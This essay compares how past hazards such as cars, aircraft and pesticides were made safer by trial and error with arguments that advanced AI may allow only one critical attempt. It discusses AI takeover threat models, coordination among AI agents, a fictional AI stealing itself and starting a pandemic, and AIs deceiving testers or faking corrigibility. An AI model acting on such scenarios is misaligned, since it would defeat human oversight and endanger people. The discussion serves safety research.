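# Time for trial-and-error learning as a criterion for comparing technology risks

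## How past hazards were controlled, and the question this raises for AI

Trial-and-error learning means making something safer by trying it, seeing how it fails, correcting it and trying again. People brought many dangerous technologies of the past two centuries under control largely in this way. Cars, aircraft and pesticides all did serious harm in their early decades, and engineers, inspectors and legislators learned from that harm what to change. Since about 2023, people debating artificial intelligence (AI) have regularly cited this record. Some expect AI to follow the same course. Others reply that cars and aircraft allowed thousands of separate accidents to learn from, while advanced AI may allow very few attempts, perhaps only one when it matters most.

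### The argument from history

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, an essay of July 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that the best reason to think people could manage AI's risks was that "we have done it before". His example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people kept the cars but adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. He thought AI was at the stage before seat belts. The essay covered a limited set of risks, including deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs and biased or invented answers, and expressly set aside what would happen once an AI could learn any subject or task. Gates had earlier that year signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, as Henshall (2023) pointed out in *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of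 AI*.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the argument to the systems that Gates had left out. "It took decades for airliners to become super safe," he said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview. He was responding to the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligent system would take over the world as soon as somebody switched it on. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to aviation's present safety. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* reported his remark that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had invented one.

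LeCun's argument depends on a premise in a longer passage, reproduced in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He says that making AI safe will be a matter of "iterative refinement", as with cars and aeroplanes, and that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". The history of the jet engine is good evidence for the first claim, but it has no bearing on the second, because a faulty engine could never have killed more people than were in the aircraft or underneath it.

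People were still making this argument in late 2026, and by then they had AI accidents to cite. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) compared AI companies with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, which all basically work as long as somebody monitors them. Gyges thought that one big incident, an OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had been enough to make companies watch their systems. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that AI has risks "like any powerful technology" and that public debate should concentrate on the near-term, obvious ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, has a similar outlook. According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he wants policymakers not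 to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that have not materialized. Under that policy, governments would regulate by trial and error, because they would wait for a harm to appear before acting.

Gates has since shifted his position, arguing in August 2026 that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions fails because those took generations and ended by creating new work for human minds, as Axios reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). His reasons concerned jobs and speed more than accidents, so he did not quite withdraw the point about car crashes. He did count control of AI among the risks now "flashing either yellow or red". He також still drew on history when he proposed an international body that would combine elements of nuclear weapons inspection, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer (Gates, 2026, *AI and the crucial decisions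 that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*).

Past technologies became "safe" only in the sense that people reduced their hazards to a level they were willing to accept, and they learned how through accidents that killed many people. Cars killed 39,254 Americans in 2024 and have killed about four million since 1899, according to *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026). The first American airmail service lost 32 of its roughly 230 pilots, about one in seven.

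### Base rates and reference classes

An argument of this kind rests on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The base rate serves as a starting estimate for a new case. Suppose a county wants to know whether a planned bridge will come in on budget. Seven of its last ten bridges did, so the starting estimate is 70 per cent. But the new bridge is a suspension bridge, and the only two suspension bridges among the ten both ran over budget. If the county counts only those, the estimate falls to zero, but it rests on just two cases. A wider reference class provides more cases, but they may be less like the new one.

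Gates and LeCun give examples rather than a count, but each has a class of precedents in mind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state theirs openly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They group AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal", and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as an autonomous agent able to resist correction would look for different precedents and might find none.

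The classes that people use also group together hazards that were controlled in different ways. Gates' 2023 essay counted nuclear weapons among the encouraging cases because, in his view, the nonproliferation regime had prevented the all-out war that his generation feared. Cars and nuclear weapons may both belong on a list of dangers that people have so far managed, but people learned to manage cars by trial and error, whereas they did not learn to prevent all-out nuclear war by going through a series of such wars.

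### What trial-and-error learning needs

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, describes learning from error as trying something, observing the outcome and trying something new to correct whatever went wrong. This process depends on five conditions, and it fails differently depending on which one is missing.

1. Somebody notices the failure. Otherwise people go on doing the harmful thing in good faith, and the damage builds up.
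2. The failure is survivable. An irretrievable failure, one after which those who made the mistake cannot try again, leaves nobody in a position to use the lesson.
3. Investigators can find the cause. If they fail, or settle on the wrong cause, the next version has the same fault.
4. The lesson carries over to the next attempt. When the new design or its surroundings differ too much from the old, people guard against a fault that no longer matters and meet one they have never seen.
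5. Somebody can impose the fix before the stakes outgrow it. Without that power, everyone may know the remedy while the hazard keeps spreading.

People can sometimes learn from a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, instead of from a failure that nobody would survive. The other conditions for learning still apply. People learn nothing from a near miss if they don't notice it or if they take it as proof that the system is robust.

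In Morone and Woodhouse's first case, pesticides, the conditions held at first and then failed one after another. Beekeepers found damage to their bees soon after farmers began to use inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Orchardists at first doubted the beekeepers. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists, whose crops depended on pollination, quickly complied. The harm was quick and visible, one cheap experiment isolated the cause, the same advice suited every orchard, and the people who had to change their behaviour stood to gain from it.

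Other harms from the same chemicals took far longer to correct. In 1891 a writer in the magazine *Garden and Forest* warned about spreading hundreds of tons of poison over the continent's fields, but the only immediate feedback was larger harvests, and use of arsenic compounds kept growing. By the 1920s some orchard soils held as much as 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and young trees struggled to survive in them. The residue was still ruining rice plants in parts of the Mississippi Valley when Morone and Woodhouse wrote. Farming survived the error, but nobody could remove the arsenic from the soil. Persuasive evidence that DDT, a later insecticide, was harmful took some twenty-five years to accumulate.

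Finding the cause sometimes took luck. In 1925, newspapers wrongly blamed spray residue on fruit for illness in Philadelphia and southern New Jersey. But federal inspectors who followed up the story found apples with very high residues, and the government made its first seizure of contaminated fruit under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Lessons also did not always last, because insects evolved and the doses growers had learned to use stopped working. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after it came into use there, and by the mid-1970s more than three hundred pest species were resistant to at least one pesticide.

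The fifth condition caused the most trouble with residues on fruit, because officials knew about the hazard but lacked the power to act on it. Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears in 1919, some with more than twenty times the residue acceptable in world trade. The federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. Then a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples, the British press ran nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about it, and Britain threatened to embargo American produce. The apple shippers' association promptly limited arsenic on fruit for export. Residues on fruit sold to Americans fell more gradually and stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

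Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had believed possible. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar persistent chemicals in American food had come uncomfortably close to the accepted limit. By the 1980s, the expected daily intake of malathion, one of the less persistent replacements, was under 1 per cent of its limit. The long lag had slowed learning but not prevented it. This supports the optimists, but how far it applies to other hazards depends on why the lag did so little damage. Pesticides poisoned soils, birds and workers gradually, and the country kept functioning well enough to run the tests and pass the laws. A lag of twenty-five years would have done more damage with a hazard that grew faster than the evidence about it.

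### What counts as enough time

When people say that a technology had time to become safe, or that AI will not have time, they can mean calendar time, the number of attempts, or how much changes from one attempt to the next.

Calendar time matters because of the feedback lag, the time between doing something harmful and learning that it was harmful. If manufacturers bring out one new compound a year and its harm takes twenty-five years to show, they will have released twenty-five compounds before anybody learns from the first. A century then has room for only four full rounds of trial and learning, however many products are released. Laws, inspectorates and treaties also take years to arrange, regardless of how many products companies release in the meantime. This institutional delay is the part of the problem that worried Gates in 2026.

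The number of attempts is separate from the time available, since even a hundred-year experiment on the whole globe is only one attempt. Thousands of orchards gave thousands of fairly independent trials, so a mistake in one place could warn growers in another. But Morone and Woodhouse observe that certain environmental policies are in effect a single experiment on the whole globe, which puts billions of people at risk together.

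Whether the fourth condition holds depends on how much the technology changes between attempts. Nearly everything investigators learn from an airliner's crashes still applies to a successor that differs only in the shape of its wingtips, but less of it applies to one with a new kind of engine.

Optimists about AI rely on different members of this set. LeCun's "decades" refer to calendar time. Gyges thinks very few attempts will be enough, because one bad incident changed how companies behave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, relies on small steps. It once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, according to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, "the way to make the next system safe" is to learn from the current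 one. The same document acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In July 2026 the company found failures in a long-running model that its existing tests had missed, corrected what it could, and concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is a fair reading, but the episode also shows that tests developed for earlier models were not enough for the new one.

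AI developers can release several versions of a system in a year, so they may get many attempts in little calendar time, with large changes between some of them. No past technology closely matches that combination. A claim that AI will or will not have "enough time" therefore means little without specifying whether it refers to the number of attempts, the calendar time, or the size of the changes between attempts.

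### An older debate about learning from error

Scholars of technology debated most of these points before anyone applied them to AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The first and fifth of the five conditions therefore conflict, because wide use makes a failure noticeable but also makes the fix hard to impose. The American apple growers of the 1920s fit this description well. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people could reverse cheaply if they went wrong, which amounts to protecting the ability to learn from errors before knowing what they will be.

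The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked a different response to the same uncertainty. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a new thing without assurance beforehand that it will do no harm. He argued that this rule forgoes safety, because most of what makes people safer came from trying things whose effects nobody could guarantee. Holding back a drug until nobody can imagine a side effect protects patients from injury by the drug, but others die for want of it, and accident statistics don't include those deaths. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know what to do about it. For everything else he recommended resilience, the capacity to recover from surprises. His case is strong for hazards that do limited harm at a time, but it assumes that somebody is left to recover,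 which a critic who fears an irretrievable failure would deny.

The study by Morone and Woodhouse falls between those positions. Social scientists generally agreed that decisions about complex problems need trial and error, yet that approach seemed unworkable for the worst environmental hazards. The trials could cover very large areas, the damage could be irreversible, the feedback could take decades, and with more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use, nobody could watch for every error at once. By that reasoning, the United States should have suffered a catastrophe from its civilian technologies, but it had not. Morone and Woodhouse considered four explanations. The country might have been lucky, or the harm might still be on its way, as with cancers that appear twenty years after an exposure. People might have reacted to each danger in isolation, in which case success with one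 would be no guide to the next. Or the good record might have come from a deliberate process, which was the explanation they set out to explore.

Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find botched regulation but found what they call "a surprisingly intelligent process" with five elements. Regulators set up protections to limit the damage from accidents they could not foresee. They erred on the side of caution, though less consistently than Morone and Woodhouse would have liked. They tested in advance where they could, rather than waiting for experience. They also set priorities among risks too numerous to treat equally, and they learned from error.

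Learning from error is one of five strategies for controlling hazards, and the other four can all begin before anybody gets hurt. Most real cases involve both trial and error and foresight, which complicates both sides of the argument about AI. Optimists who credit a technology's safety to trial and error may be overlooking the part foresight played. Sceptics who want to exclude every hazard that people corrected after accidents may also be excluding evidence about foresight.

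The study cannot rule out luck and does not claim to. It notes that the ecosystem had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected, which is partly why learning from error worked. The clean record it reports also depends on its scope. For defensible reasons, it counted only unintended harm from civilian technology inside the United States, on a scale of thousands of deaths a year. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by the American company Union Carbide, killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. It was the worst civilian technological disaster in history up to that time, but it did not count against the American record because it happened outside the United States.

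In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) extended the doubts about trial and error to existential risks, which he defined as those where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that people developed their habits for dealing with danger through long experience with hazards such as wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, Bhopal, Chernobyl, influenza and two world wars. Those disasters happened many times or left many survivors, and people adjusted. With existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so a policy of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work. People would have to foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it, without much help from institutions that developed in response to smaller disasters.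 His list of such risks already included a superintelligent machine whose makers had mistakenly given it the wrong goals.

Part of Bostrom's claim is true by definition, because nobody can recover from an existential outcome and learn from it. Whether smaller failures would come first and teach enough is an open question. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that some existential risks have milder versions, such as small meteor impacts, which help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. He adds that most of the serious risks have no precedent. LeCun and OpenAI in effect dispute this for AI, because they expect lesser failures to arrive first and to teach the makers of later systems what they need to know. Wildavsky's defence of trial and error depends on the same assumption. Even if a large AI failure would be final, the history of cars and pesticides is informative about AI if small failures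 come early and resemble the large one more than superficially. Otherwise, AI's makers could not repeat the process which that history describes.

People have brought some past hazards under control by trial and error. Is this evidence that they will make AI safe, if a serious mistake with advanced AI might leave them few or no chances to try again?

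## The argument that advanced AI allows only one critical attempt

Critics of the comparison with cars and aircraft argue that a serious enough failure of advanced AI would leave nobody able to correct it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. In June 2022 he published a list of reasons to expect disaster, and *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes its central passage. Alignment means getting an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that people must get it right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level "kills everybody on Earth". In his view, people could gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand,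 but they could not learn from a failure at the dangerous level.

Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved with repeated attempts. If everyone could go back four years after each disaster and try again, he thought researchers would find out within a century which ideas worked. He restated the argument in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

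A first critical try is the first time people place an AI system, or a group of them, where they could not recover from a failure of alignment. The argument that such a try would probably go wrong combines three claims: that failures above some level of capability are irretrievable, that tests below that level do not teach enough about systems above it, and that developers have too little time between those tests and the first system above the level. If failures stay recoverable, there is no critical try, and people can go on learning from them as they did with pesticides. If failures do become irretrievable, developers could be unprepared either because their tests cannot reveal the faults that matter, even with decades more testing, or because they have no time to run tests that could.

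### Whether a failure would be final

Having only one attempt is often harmless, and becomes alarming only when there is some reason to expect that attempt to fail. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they assume nobody has poisoned it and could not learn from being wrong. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely.

Not every threat of extinction involves a critical try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay asked whether the label would fit every such threat, in which case it would add nothing. Another replied that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts. If people spotted an asteroid years ahead, they could send a mission to deflect it and, if that failed, send another before the asteroid arrived. If they instead built a shield close to Earth, they would not find out whether it worked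 until the asteroid reached it. Launching a superintelligence would resemble relying on the shield, because a misaligned one could stop its makers from launching another.

Carlsmith defines the first critical try by the first "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of one or more AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Whether a system has this ability depends on the opposition it faces. Until AI systems gain it, people are safe because an attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

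| Type of decisive strategic advantage | What it means | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder, since people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
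| Short-term correlation | AI agents that sought power separately, within a short period, would disempower nearly everyone | Harder still, since preventing communication between agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Easier than the short-term type, since people have longer to notice and correct each case |

Coordination between AIs is a difficulty because the obvious defence against one dangerous AI agent is another AI. A company might need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, or a second AI to supervise an assistant whose work nobody understands. Together, these AIs could have the power that none of them has alone. Carlsmith suggests relying more on software that is not an agent, on defences whose properties people can verify, and on limits to how AI agents communicate. He expects the limits on communication to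 help most with systems only somewhat more capable than people.

Many AI systems could fail around the same time without conspiring. A war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more attractive to many of them at once, or one system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If two systems escaped their developers' control six months apart, people might deal with the first before the second caused trouble, but they might not if the escapes were only a few days apart.

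On this account, developers and governments have some control over whether a failure would be irretrievable, because they can affect how much power AI systems hold and how easily they can combine. But Carlsmith thinks it likely that some set of AI agents will eventually gain a coordination advantage if development continues unabated. His proposals are therefore better at delaying the first critical try than at preventing it. People may also not notice when it arrives, because a takeover's chance of success may rise gradually from one system to the next.

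Yudkowsky argues that having several superintelligences police one another would not escape the problem. If the plan failed, he says, everyone would be dead and nobody could try another, so the plan is itself part of the single attempt. He also expects the superintelligences to make a deal with one another that excludes people. His argument has less force against Carlsmith's proposal to keep AI systems too weak to take over, whether alone or together, because if that succeeded, no failure would be final.

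Kraus (2025) doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily win. His article, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could stop the AI at each step. AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI's messages and memory for signs of malice. Even a superhuman scientist might need a long time to invent new weapons, with billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents in the way. These obstacles would make a takeover less likely, though Kraus does not think they make the risk small enough to ignore.

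An AI that wanted to take over would also face a critical try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that in the scenario *AI 2027*, people catch a misaligned system called Agent-4 on its first attempt to exist undetected. People would have been less likely to catch Agent-4 if it could have gone back and tried again.

### Whether safe tests teach enough

Some readers took the 2022 list to mean that people could learn nothing about alignment before the critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accused Yudkowsky of often conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that no earlier experiment can teach them anything about it. Christiano agreed with the first and rejected the second. In 2026 Yudkowsky said plainly that earlier experience does teach something. He wrote that engineers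 who had never flown a space probe would do worse than those who had, but that even experienced engineers lose probes. He claims that the lessons may be too few or too unreliable.

Yudkowsky's main reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which something is tested and those in which it is used. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that could not kill everyone, and an AI that reasons correctly will know which situation it is in. More careful laboratory work would not remove this difference. He writes, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." He compares the problem to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The same person could repay the ten dollars and steal the billion, because only the larger sum is worth stealing.

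Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line as a historical example. As he tells it, France began building this hugely expensive chain of forts along most of its borders in 1929. The designers had studied the First World War, and their forts would easily have won it. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to bring up troops. The commanders disregarded some war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly, kept French bombers away from the crossing and defeated France. Although French soldiers could learn from a lost battle before the next one, France had no chance to rebuild its forts in the right place after losing the war.

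The example shows how experience can make people confidently wrong, which is worse than leaving them ignorant. It is weaker evidence about how often single attempts fail. A commenter pointed out that Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. When two sides fight one decisive war, one of them usually wins, so having only one chance does not make failure especially likely. Another commenter added that a single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a best-of-five series would. A third attributed part of the German success to new weapons, including a portable explosive that glider-borne troops used against the bunkers of a Belgian fortress.

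Unlike in a war, every participant in an engineering project can fail, so the German victory does not show that aligning a superintelligence is an even bet. But Yudkowsky's main examples, the Maginot Line and two lost space probes, all ended badly. A base rate for single attempts would also have to include successes, such as the moon landing, which Carlsmith cites. Carlsmith attributes such successes to work in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. Whether AI developers have such settings remains in dispute.

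Christiano thinks researchers can, to a large extent, learn about alignment by trial and error. They can build small models of alignment failures and try to understand what happens inside a system. The 2022 list assumed that alignment learned at a low level of intelligence would have to survive a drastic leap to a high one. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require such a leap, because developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased.

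The list also argued that many problems would stay hidden until AI was already dangerous, partly because a deceptive system would conceal them. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they will lose regardless of the other problems, but solving it would let them see those problems and work on them. That is a good reason to work on deception first, but solving it does not guarantee that the other problems will appear early enough, since researchers can miss a fault even when the system isn't concealing it.

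Christiano concedes that AI differs from ordinary engineering in that an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, whereas an aircraft maker whose designs crash has to fix them before it can sell many. Experiments may show what is wrong, but nothing forces the AI company to act on the results. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem less.

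Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try played down the value of trial and error on non-critical ones. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, he argued that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AI can change that probability substantially. The size of the change depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries but disagrees about how well people can prepare for them.

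Several other commenters reached the same diagnosis. Yudkowsky's defenders said he had always asked whether people would learn *enough*, while critics kept answering whether they would learn *anything*. His critics replied that the essay offered no argument that could settle how much people would learn. The critics are right about the essay, since a handful of historical failures can show that too few lessons may carry over, but not how likely that is. Christiano and Marks do not give a figure either. They describe ways lessons could carry over, but only comparisons between weaker and stronger AI systems could show how much they do.

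### How faults stay hidden

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives reasons to expect testing to miss some faults. He argues that people will probably survive if trial and error works for alignment, so anyone trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases in which it fails. This argument concerns research priorities and does not establish how probable those cases are.

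He thinks hidden problems are among the most basic causes of failure. In his example, a software executive worries about the number of error messages on a dashboard and pays developers to reduce it. The developers make the program fail silently instead of reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody sees what needs fixing.

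Wentworth believes that developers do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate an AI's outputs and the developer trains it to produce outputs they rate highly. This corrects faults that the raters notice, but it also favours any bad behaviour they consistently overlook, even if the AI has no intention to deceive and little capability. He considers the objection that large organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He answers that people in the twentieth century did not have the means to wipe out the species.

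Testers may also fail to look for the right thing. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works and he shares the plans, but somebody later discovers that it converts easily into a bomb. Testing had not revealed this because nobody had asked about bombs. An AI could suggest better questions, but people might be unable to judge its suggestions. A medieval lord who knew nothing of gunpowder could not tell which adviser to believe if one said that a stranger's powder would explode and another said that it gave visions of distant places.

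Slow harm causes a similar problem. The damage from leaded petrol took decades of wide use to appear, so a laboratory test of an engine could not have revealed it. Some goals may have no adequate test at all. Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano, who observed that someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and count the results. There is no such simple way to measure success in helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice.

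Most of these faults would not be fatal by themselves. People eventually learned that leaded petrol was harmful, and an AI company may discover a fault that its tests missed. The danger arises if the fault remains when people can no longer recover from a failure. Wentworth's examples show that a long series of successful tests may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same problem applies to using the "number of attempts" to measure whether there is enough time for trial and error.

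Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay added reasons why an AI might behave differently in the dangerous setting than in tests. Developers may have changed its design or training since the last thorough tests. The AI may recognise a test and behave accordingly, which rockets and cars cannot do. Its aims may also change over long operation as it meets new ideas and arguments. One commenter compared this to the difference between running a car for a day in a workshop and driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

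### An example with twenty faults

The number of faults left after safe trials depends heavily on how many faults those trials cannot reveal. Suppose an AI system begins with 20 faults, and each safe trial removes on average half of the remaining faults that it can reveal. If safe trials can reveal all 20, the expected number left after *n* trials is 20 × (1/2)^*n*, or about 0.6 after five trials.

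Suppose that 4 of the 20 faults appear only in the dangerous setting. Trials still remove the other 16 at the same rate, so the expected number left after *n* trials is 4 + 16 × (1/2)^*n*. After five trials it is 4.5. Further trials barely help, because the number cannot fall below 4. In an intermediate case, trials still do not reveal these four faults, but what people learn from each trial incidentally removes a tenth of the hidden faults that remain.

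| Safe trials | All 20 faults can appear in safe trials | 4 faults appear only in the dangerous setting | The same 4 are hidden, but each trial's lessons remove a tenth of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The developer would see almost the same test results in all three cases. After ten trials, nearly all the faults that testing can reveal are gone, so the results look excellent whether there are zero hidden faults or four. The developer therefore cannot tell from a clean test record which column of the table describes the real system.

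The example also shows that making trials more realistic can reduce the risk more than doubling their number. Suppose that each fault left in the system has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irretrievable failure, independently of the others. With no hidden faults, the chance of avoiding such a failure is 94 per cent after five trials and more than 99 per cent after ten. With four hidden faults, and no lessons that carry over to them, it is 62 per cent after five trials and 66 per cent after ten. If the developer instead ran five trials in a more realistic setting that exposed two of the four hidden faults, the chance would rise to 77 per cent.

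The figures are invented, but the same terms can describe the disagreement about transfer. Yudkowsky expects trials to leave many important faults hidden and to teach few lessons that apply to them. Christiano and Marks expect trials to expose more of the faults, or to teach lessons that help with the rest. Even modest transfer makes a large difference if there is time for enough trials.

### Whether careful iteration could succeed

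Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, imagines this process under favourable conditions in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He describes a fictional AI called Yunna, roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct her or shut her down, but the training has flaws. A wise and cautious person is in charge. Specialists examine Yunna's mind, she reasons in language that people can read, and the staff set traps to catch misbehaviour. Harms asks whether the staff could improve her step by step until she was fully corrigible.

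He thinks they would probably fail, but he does not think anyone can know that. He groups Wentworth's reasons for failure into three and gives a high guess for the chance that each causes disaster: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster from all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

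Harms offers this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each risk were half as large, the chance of success would be 43 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, though an operator careful enough to avoid one kind of failure might also be better at avoiding the others. But Harms left out politics and competition between developers, so a real project could do worse than his imaginary one.

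A commenter objected to an earlier step in the reasoning, arguing that training Yunna to appear corrigible does not select directly for what goes on in her mind. She could learn to report convincingly that she had searched her own thoughts for misbehaviour without doing so, and this might be easier to learn than actually searching. Harms compared the problem with teaching algebra. A student who answers one equation correctly might be cheating, but a teacher who takes away electronic devices, sets harder questions and asks for explanations gradually gains evidence of understanding. The commenter replied that people who rely on such indirect measures are often measuring something other than what they think. Harms's comparison works better for abilities than for motives, because a student cannot fake the ability to solve a hard equation unaided, but an AI may have a reason to fake good intentions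 for as long as people are testing it.

### Whether there is time

Speed also mattered in the Maginot Line example. German battalions came through the Ardennes one after another, but France could not learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. France had expected the Germans to be slower and its own response to be quicker. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay restated the whole problem in terms of control, saying that a system becomes unmanageable when it goes off course faster than people can notice and correct it. For AI, too, the time available has to be compared with the time that correction takes.

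Kraus questions whether there will be a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study safely and AI so powerful that a failure could not be reversed. He argues that without a sudden jump in capability, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Gradual progress would help, since neighbouring systems would resemble each other more closely. But some system will still be the first that could take over, and small steps reduce the risk only if earlier systems reveal what would go wrong with later ones. A commenter gave the example that if a large enough nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, setting off a series of slightly larger ones does not make the last one safe.

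Others argue that progress will be slower than people fear. Many forecasts of a sudden jump assume that superintelligence will arrive soon after AI can do AI research by itself. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating this research is not sufficient. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even after new AI capabilities are invented, they will spread slowly through the economy, which leaves time to adapt.

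Slow diffusion is a good answer to dangers that grow with adoption. If hospitals and power companies take years to introduce AI, they can learn from early failures before much depends on it. It is a weaker answer if the critical attempt happens inside an AI company, where a developer can use a new model to work on its successor without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow adoption would still help, because an escaped AI would find fewer weapons, factories and laboratories controlled by other AI systems.

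Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, but he thinks the world could still go from feeling its large effects to being unrecognisable within years, perhaps months. He has some hope that AI itself will help, because systems that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised the possibility that research on making AI more capable is much easier to automate than alignment research. In that case, AI labour would improve safety only if developers held back on capability while it did the alignment work.

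There may also be more than one critical attempt. Another commenter expected each generation of AI to help build the next, with several points at which people had to succeed first time under new conditions. He guessed that they would have about a two-thirds chance of passing one such point. Their chance of passing two would be 44 per cent if the points were independent, and between 44 and 67 per cent if success at the first made success at the second more likely, as it might if an aligned AI helped with its successor. He suggested realistic tests to make such an attempt less novel, and layers of monitoring to make it less critical.

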